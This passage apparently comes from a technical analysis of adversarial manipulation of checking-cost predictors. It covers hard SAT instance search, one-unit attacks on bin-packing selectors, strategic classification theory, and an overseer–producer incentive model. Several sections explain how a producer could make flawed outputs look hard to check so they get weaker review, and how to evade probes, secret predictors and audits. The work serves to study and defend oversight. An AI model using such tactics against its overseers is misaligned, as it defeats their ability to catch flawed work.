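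A search can also use measured runtimes directly. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) gave a general-purpose optimisation program control over every clause of a formula with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses. The program proposed a formula, received the runtime of the fastest of three solvers, and used it to choose the next proposal. In runs of up to 100,000 proposals, it found a formula that took 12 seconds. A typical random formula of that size took about 0.01 seconds, and the hardest found by random search with the same number of attempts took 0.07 seconds.

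This formula resembled an easy one. It had five clauses per variable, well above the ratio at which random formulas are hardest. The number of times each variable appeared varied about as much as in a random formula, and there were no duplicate clauses. A model based on size and the clause-to-variable ratio would therefore get its runtime wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Fravel and colleagues did not test a hardness model, and richer features might have revealed the difference. But a producer could use the same search to maximise the gap between measured and predicted runtime.

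Fravel and colleagues estimate that their recommended search procedure takes a few hundred to a few thousand processor-hours per problem, and each candidate takes longer to test as the instances become harder. A producer searching this way for a formula that exceeds a one-hour budget might have to run the solver for an hour on many candidates.

A producer could also use language models. In *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026), they write programs that generate instances on which a chosen heuristic's answers are much worse than optimal.

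### Misleading a selector with tiny changes

Hart, Renau and colleagues (2024) attacked a selector directly in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances*. They studied bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and must go into bins that each hold 150 units. The first-fit rule puts an item in the first bin with room for it, and the best-fit rule puts it in the bin where it leaves the least space. Neither rule is always better, so a neural network uses the list of item sizes to predict which will pack the items more tightly. This selector predicts packing quality rather than runtime.

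The two datasets each had 2,000 instances, with 120 items per instance in the first and 250 in the second. The selectors were right on 93.5 percent of test instances in the first dataset and 95.5 percent in the second. Hart and colleagues then took instances the selectors had classified correctly and changed some of the item sizes, which ranged from 20 to 100, by one unit.

For each instance, they tried 500 random patterns of changes. At least one pattern misled the selector on more than half the instances in the 120-item dataset and about 97 percent in the other. On the remaining instances, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising patterns. It misled the selector on about 33 percent of those in the 120-item dataset and 57 percent in the other. The selector for the other dataset, which had the higher test accuracy, was thus much easier to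 mislead.

These percentages count an instance as vulnerable if at least one pattern works, so they do not measure the chance that one random change will succeed. A producer must query the selector, or a good copy of it, to find which pattern works. For the 120-item dataset, the evolutionary algorithm typically needed about 1,500 queries.

Some of the mistakes also reflect how sensitive the problem itself is. On 61 percent of the 120-item instances that evolution made the selector misjudge, every successful pattern changed which rule packed better, but the selector did not change its choice. On 27 percent, the better rule stayed the same and the selector switched. The study does not report how much packing quality the wrong choices lost. The loss may be very small when the two rules perform almost equally well.

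### Hard instances for every fast algorithm

The examples so far concern particular solvers and models. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) proves a more general result. If P and NP differ, then for every polynomial-time algorithm that tries to decide SAT, there is a polynomial-time program that generates formulas the algorithm gets wrong with probability greater than one sixth, for infinitely many formula lengths.

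The proof uses the algorithm against itself. Let $B$ be the algorithm.

1. Build a search program $S$ that uses $B$ to find solutions. Whenever $B$ answers "satisfiable", $S$ sets one variable to true and then to false, asks $B$ about both results, and continues with one that $B$ calls satisfiable. If $B$ calls both unsatisfiable, at least one of its three answers is wrong.
2. Consider the statement "some satisfiable formula of length $n$ exists for which $S$ finds no solution". A computer can check an example of such a formula quickly, so one can translate the statement into a SAT instance $\varphi$. If P and NP differ, $S$ must fail somewhere, and the statement is true for infinitely many $n$.
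3. Run $S$ on $\varphi$. If $B$ answers "unsatisfiable", it is wrong about $\varphi$. If $S$ gets stuck, it has found three formulas, and $B$ is wrong about at least one of them.
4. If $S$ finds a solution to $\varphi$, that solution describes a satisfiable formula on which $S$ fails. Running $S$ on that formula exposes a mistake by $B$.

The result is at most three formulas, at least one of which $B$ gets wrong. For randomised algorithms, the theorem needs a similar unproved premise. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* showed how to raise the error rate to just under one third.

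Suppose an overseer runs a complete solver for $n^3$ steps on a formula of length $n$ and answers "unsatisfiable" if the solver has not finished. This is a polynomial-time algorithm, and it is wrong only about satisfiable formulas that the solver cannot finish in time. By the theorem, if P and NP differ, a producer can generate such formulas. The same is true for any other polynomial cutoff.

The theorem is of limited use to a producer. The generator has to run the algorithm, so it needs more computing time than the overseer spends. It also needs the algorithm's code, although Gutfreund and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Atserias that requires only the ability to query the algorithm if it is a small circuit. Since $\varphi$ has to describe a whole run of the search program, it may be far too large to use in practice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the formulas will have short predicted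 runtimes.

The producer also does not learn which of the three formulas the algorithm gets wrong, or a solution to that formula. Gutfreund and colleagues leave open whether a producer can always generate a hard formula together with its solution if P and NP differ. It can if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. A producer that builds its formulas from such a function always knows the solution, so it can give an overseer a certificate that is quick to check.

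### Publishing a rule that people can respond to

Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people or organisations respond to the rule used to classify them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

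They describe a game with two moves. First, a designer publishes a rule $f$, which gives each list of features $x$ the value 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The other player then changes $x$ to $\Delta(x)$, at a cost $c(x, \Delta(x))$, choosing the change that gives the best result after costs:

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,\big[f(y) - c(x, y)\big].$$

The designer's score is the probability that its decision on the changed features, $f(\Delta(x))$, matches the correct label of the original features, $h(x)$. The other player gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, so it changes $x$ only if the penalty for the change is less than 2.

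In the school's case, suppose a book costs \$10 and a family would spend any amount below \$1,000 to get a place. The school wants to admit children whose families owned more than 100 books before the rule was announced. If it asks for 101 books, a family with only two can buy the other 99. If it asks for 200, only families that already had more than 100 will qualify, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. However, a family with 150 books has to buy 50 useless ones.

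Hardt and colleagues proved that such a shifted threshold is close to the best possible rule for "separable" cost functions. In the simplest case, each list of features $x$ has a number $g(x)$, and the cost of changing $x$ to $y$ is $\max\{0, g(y) - g(x)\}$. A player who wants to be accepted moves to the accepted list with the lowest $g$, so only that lowest value matters, and the designer can accept every list whose $g$ is above some threshold. Features that a player can change at zero cost therefore add nothing to the rule.

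This assumption is restrictive. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, for any two lists of features, it makes changing one into the other free in at least one direction. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, even if the designer knows every correct label.

Here the overseer is the designer and the producer is the other player. The model suggests that a predictor should rely on features that are difficult or self-defeating to fake. Padding a formula with Horn clauses takes almost no effort, so the share of Horn clauses is a poor choice. By contrast, Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer can get past a filter by removing the link to a malicious site, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method was more accurate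 than a standard classifier, even with little gaming and inaccurate assumptions about how hard gaming is.

The model assumes that altering the features leaves the correct label unchanged. In hardness prediction, however, altering a problem instance can change its true difficulty, just as changing item sizes sometimes changed which packing rule was better.

### What a producer gains by looking hard

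Suppose an overseer's full check catches a flaw 90 percent of the time. Outputs that the predictor flags as hard would take too long to check in full, so the overseer gives them a lighter review, which catches a flaw 30 percent of the time. Making a flawed output look hard instead of easy therefore raises its chance of acceptance from 10 to 70 percent. The producer gains from doing this whenever the burden of the extra effort is less than 60 percent of the value of acceptance.

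If 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, the overseer accepts 5 of them when they all look easy to check and 35 when they all look hard. The harm comes from giving hard outputs a weaker check, and it can happen even when the predictor correctly rates these outputs as hard.

The overseer could instead reject every output that it cannot check in full. Appearing hard to check would then lower a flawed output's chance of acceptance from 10 percent to zero, so the producer would have no incentive to make flawed outputs look hard. But if 60 of the 950 sound outputs are hard to check, the overseer loses all 60 to avoid accepting 30 extra flawed ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a flawed output is more than twice as bad as losing a sound one.

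A stricter check for hard outputs creates the opposite incentive. If outputs flagged as hard get a check that catches 95 percent of flaws and the rest get one that catches 60 percent, a producer gains by making a flawed output look easy, because its chance of acceptance rises from 5 to 40 percent. This incentive disappears only when both checks are equally likely to catch a flaw.

Random full checks reduce the producer's gain from disguising a flaw but don't remove it. In the original example, fully checking a quarter of the flagged outputs lowers a disguised flaw's chance of acceptance from 70 to 55 percent. Penalties can do more. If the penalty for getting caught is as large as the benefit of acceptance, the producer loses on average by submitting a flawed output that looks easy, since it fails nine times in ten. A flawed output that looks hard is still worth submitting, even with the random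 checks.

### Probing features

Probing features would probably expose the padded formula, because the solver would finish the easy part quickly and then make little progress on the rest.

A producer that knows the probes can run them too, and submit only instances that look normal for the first few seconds. The overseer can make this harder by updating the prediction throughout the run, as Haim and Walsh did for MiniSat. The instances then have to look normal for longer, but the overseer discovers the problem only after using part of the budget. Probes also take time on every output, including those not meant to mislead.

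Using a new random seed for each probe removes some of the producer's advantage. In experiments on the travelling salesman problem, Fravel and colleagues found that some of the hardness depended on the seeds used in the search. One instance took 10 seconds with those seeds but 1.3 seconds with new ones. Other instances kept most of their difficulty. The runtime of the best instance from the main experiment fell from 13.5 to 8 seconds, and a scheduling instance took almost four minutes with both sets of seeds.

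### Secret and random features

An overseer could keep the predictor secret, but Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as a robust solution because information can leak and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) likewise argues that people respond to secrecy by learning the rule and gaming it. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) models this learning with agents who start from a set of candidate rules and update their beliefs with each decision they observe.

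Keeping a rule secret can even backfire. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a designer who keeps updating a rule while agents see only past versions. In the paper's standard model, an agent who sees the current rule and cannot satisfy it leaves its features alone, so the designer sees the true ones. An agent who has to guess from old rules may change its features anyway, which makes it harder for the designer to learn from the rule's mistakes.

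Shao and colleagues proved that this can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly agents forget old rules. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is about 10. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different feature lists that agents can turn into the same one. These are worst cases for designers who do not randomise, and they assume agents know the past rules exactly. A producer that has never seen any version of the predictor is less able to mislead it.

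A designer can also disclose a rule only in part. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers releasing some information about the rule, as with credit scores, whose general outline is public but whose exact formula is secret. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) have the designer choose both a rule and a set of possible rules to announce, so people do not know which one applies.

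Random choices made after the output arrives are safer than a fixed secret, because nothing can leak beforehand. Suppose an overseer trains ten predictors, each on a random half of the features, and picks one at random for each output. A disguise that fools four of them works 40 percent of the time, even if the producer knows all ten. But each predictor uses fewer features, so it may be less accurate on honest outputs. The producer's best response is to shift most features at once, as heavy padding does, which fools nearly all ten predictors.

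### Rewriting outputs into a standard form

If the overseer converts every output into a standard form before computing its features, the producer gains nothing from differences that the conversion removes. Ordinary simplification would eliminate the four contradictory clauses on $y$ and $z$ at once, and it would remove much of the Horn padding if the padding clauses were easy enough to satisfy.

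This works only for differences that leave the problem unchanged. The formulas for factoring 141 and 209 encode different problems, so no standard form should merge them. The attack on bin packing also changes the problem. The overseer could round the item sizes to the nearest ten before giving them to the selector, which would hide most one-unit changes. However, items of 50 and 100 fit together in a bin of 150, but items of 51 and 100 do not, so rounding also removes information that can determine which rule packs better.

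Perfectly standardising even equivalent instances can take a lot of computation, as Amrollahi and colleagues showed for SMT queries. With heavier rewriting, the overseer also has to make sure that the rewritten output has the same flaws as the original. For digital circuits, proving that two versions always give the same output is itself a SAT problem and can be hard.

### Several dissimilar checkers

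A producer may find it easy to defeat one solver but difficult to defeat several that work in different ways. Fravel and colleagues measured this for two Kissat-style clause-learning setups, one of them with symmetry breaking (which avoids searching equivalent cases repeatedly), for CryptoMiniSat, which reasons about odd and even sums, and for march, which looks ahead before each guess. The times are in seconds, with a cutoff of 60:

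| Formula | Kissat | CaDiCaL with symmetry breaking | CryptoMiniSat | march |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pigeons in 11 holes | 36.2 | 0.009 | Over 60 | 59.6 |
| Tseitin formula (contradictory odd and even sums) | 10.4 | 0.008 | 0.80 | Over 60 |
| Found by searching against three solvers | 9.2 | 17.8 | Over 60 | 0.63 |
| Found by searching against these four | 2.1 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 1.36 |
| Van der Waerden formula (patterns in coloured numbers) | Over 60 | Over 60 | Over 60 | Over 60 |

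Some solvers fail on the pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas, but another solves them in less than a hundredth of a second. The formula in the third row came from a search that did not include the solver march, which solves it in under a second. An overseer may therefore undo much of the producer's work by adding a solver the producer did not expect.

The producer can respond by including all the solvers in its search. The formula in the fourth row is hard for all four, and even the fastest takes more than 130 times as long on it as on a typical random formula. A producer with expert knowledge can supply even harder formulas, such as the van der Waerden formula, which none of the solvers finished within a minute.

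Running all four solvers in parallel also makes every ordinary check take longer. The overseer could save time by using a selector to choose one solver, but the producer could then try to mislead the selector.

### Retraining on instances that misled the model

In the bin-packing attack, the evolutionary algorithm turned 293 of the 120-item instances into almost 26 million variants that the selector misjudged. Hart and colleagues suggest using such variants to train more robust models but did not test this. The variants came from relatively few original instances, so a retrained model might learn to handle variants of those instances but remain vulnerable to others.

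The producer can also respond to the retrained model, and then the overseer has to retrain again. Ideally the overseer would choose a model that already allows for the producer's best response, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best such model is computationally intractable in general. Repeated retraining may still make each new disguise harder for the producer to find.

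Retraining also requires examples of successful disguises. If a disguise leads a reviewer to accept a flawed output, only an audit can reveal it. If audits cover 2 percent of accepted outputs and a producer gets 50 flawed outputs accepted with the same disguise, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them is audited, so the overseer may have no example to retrain on.
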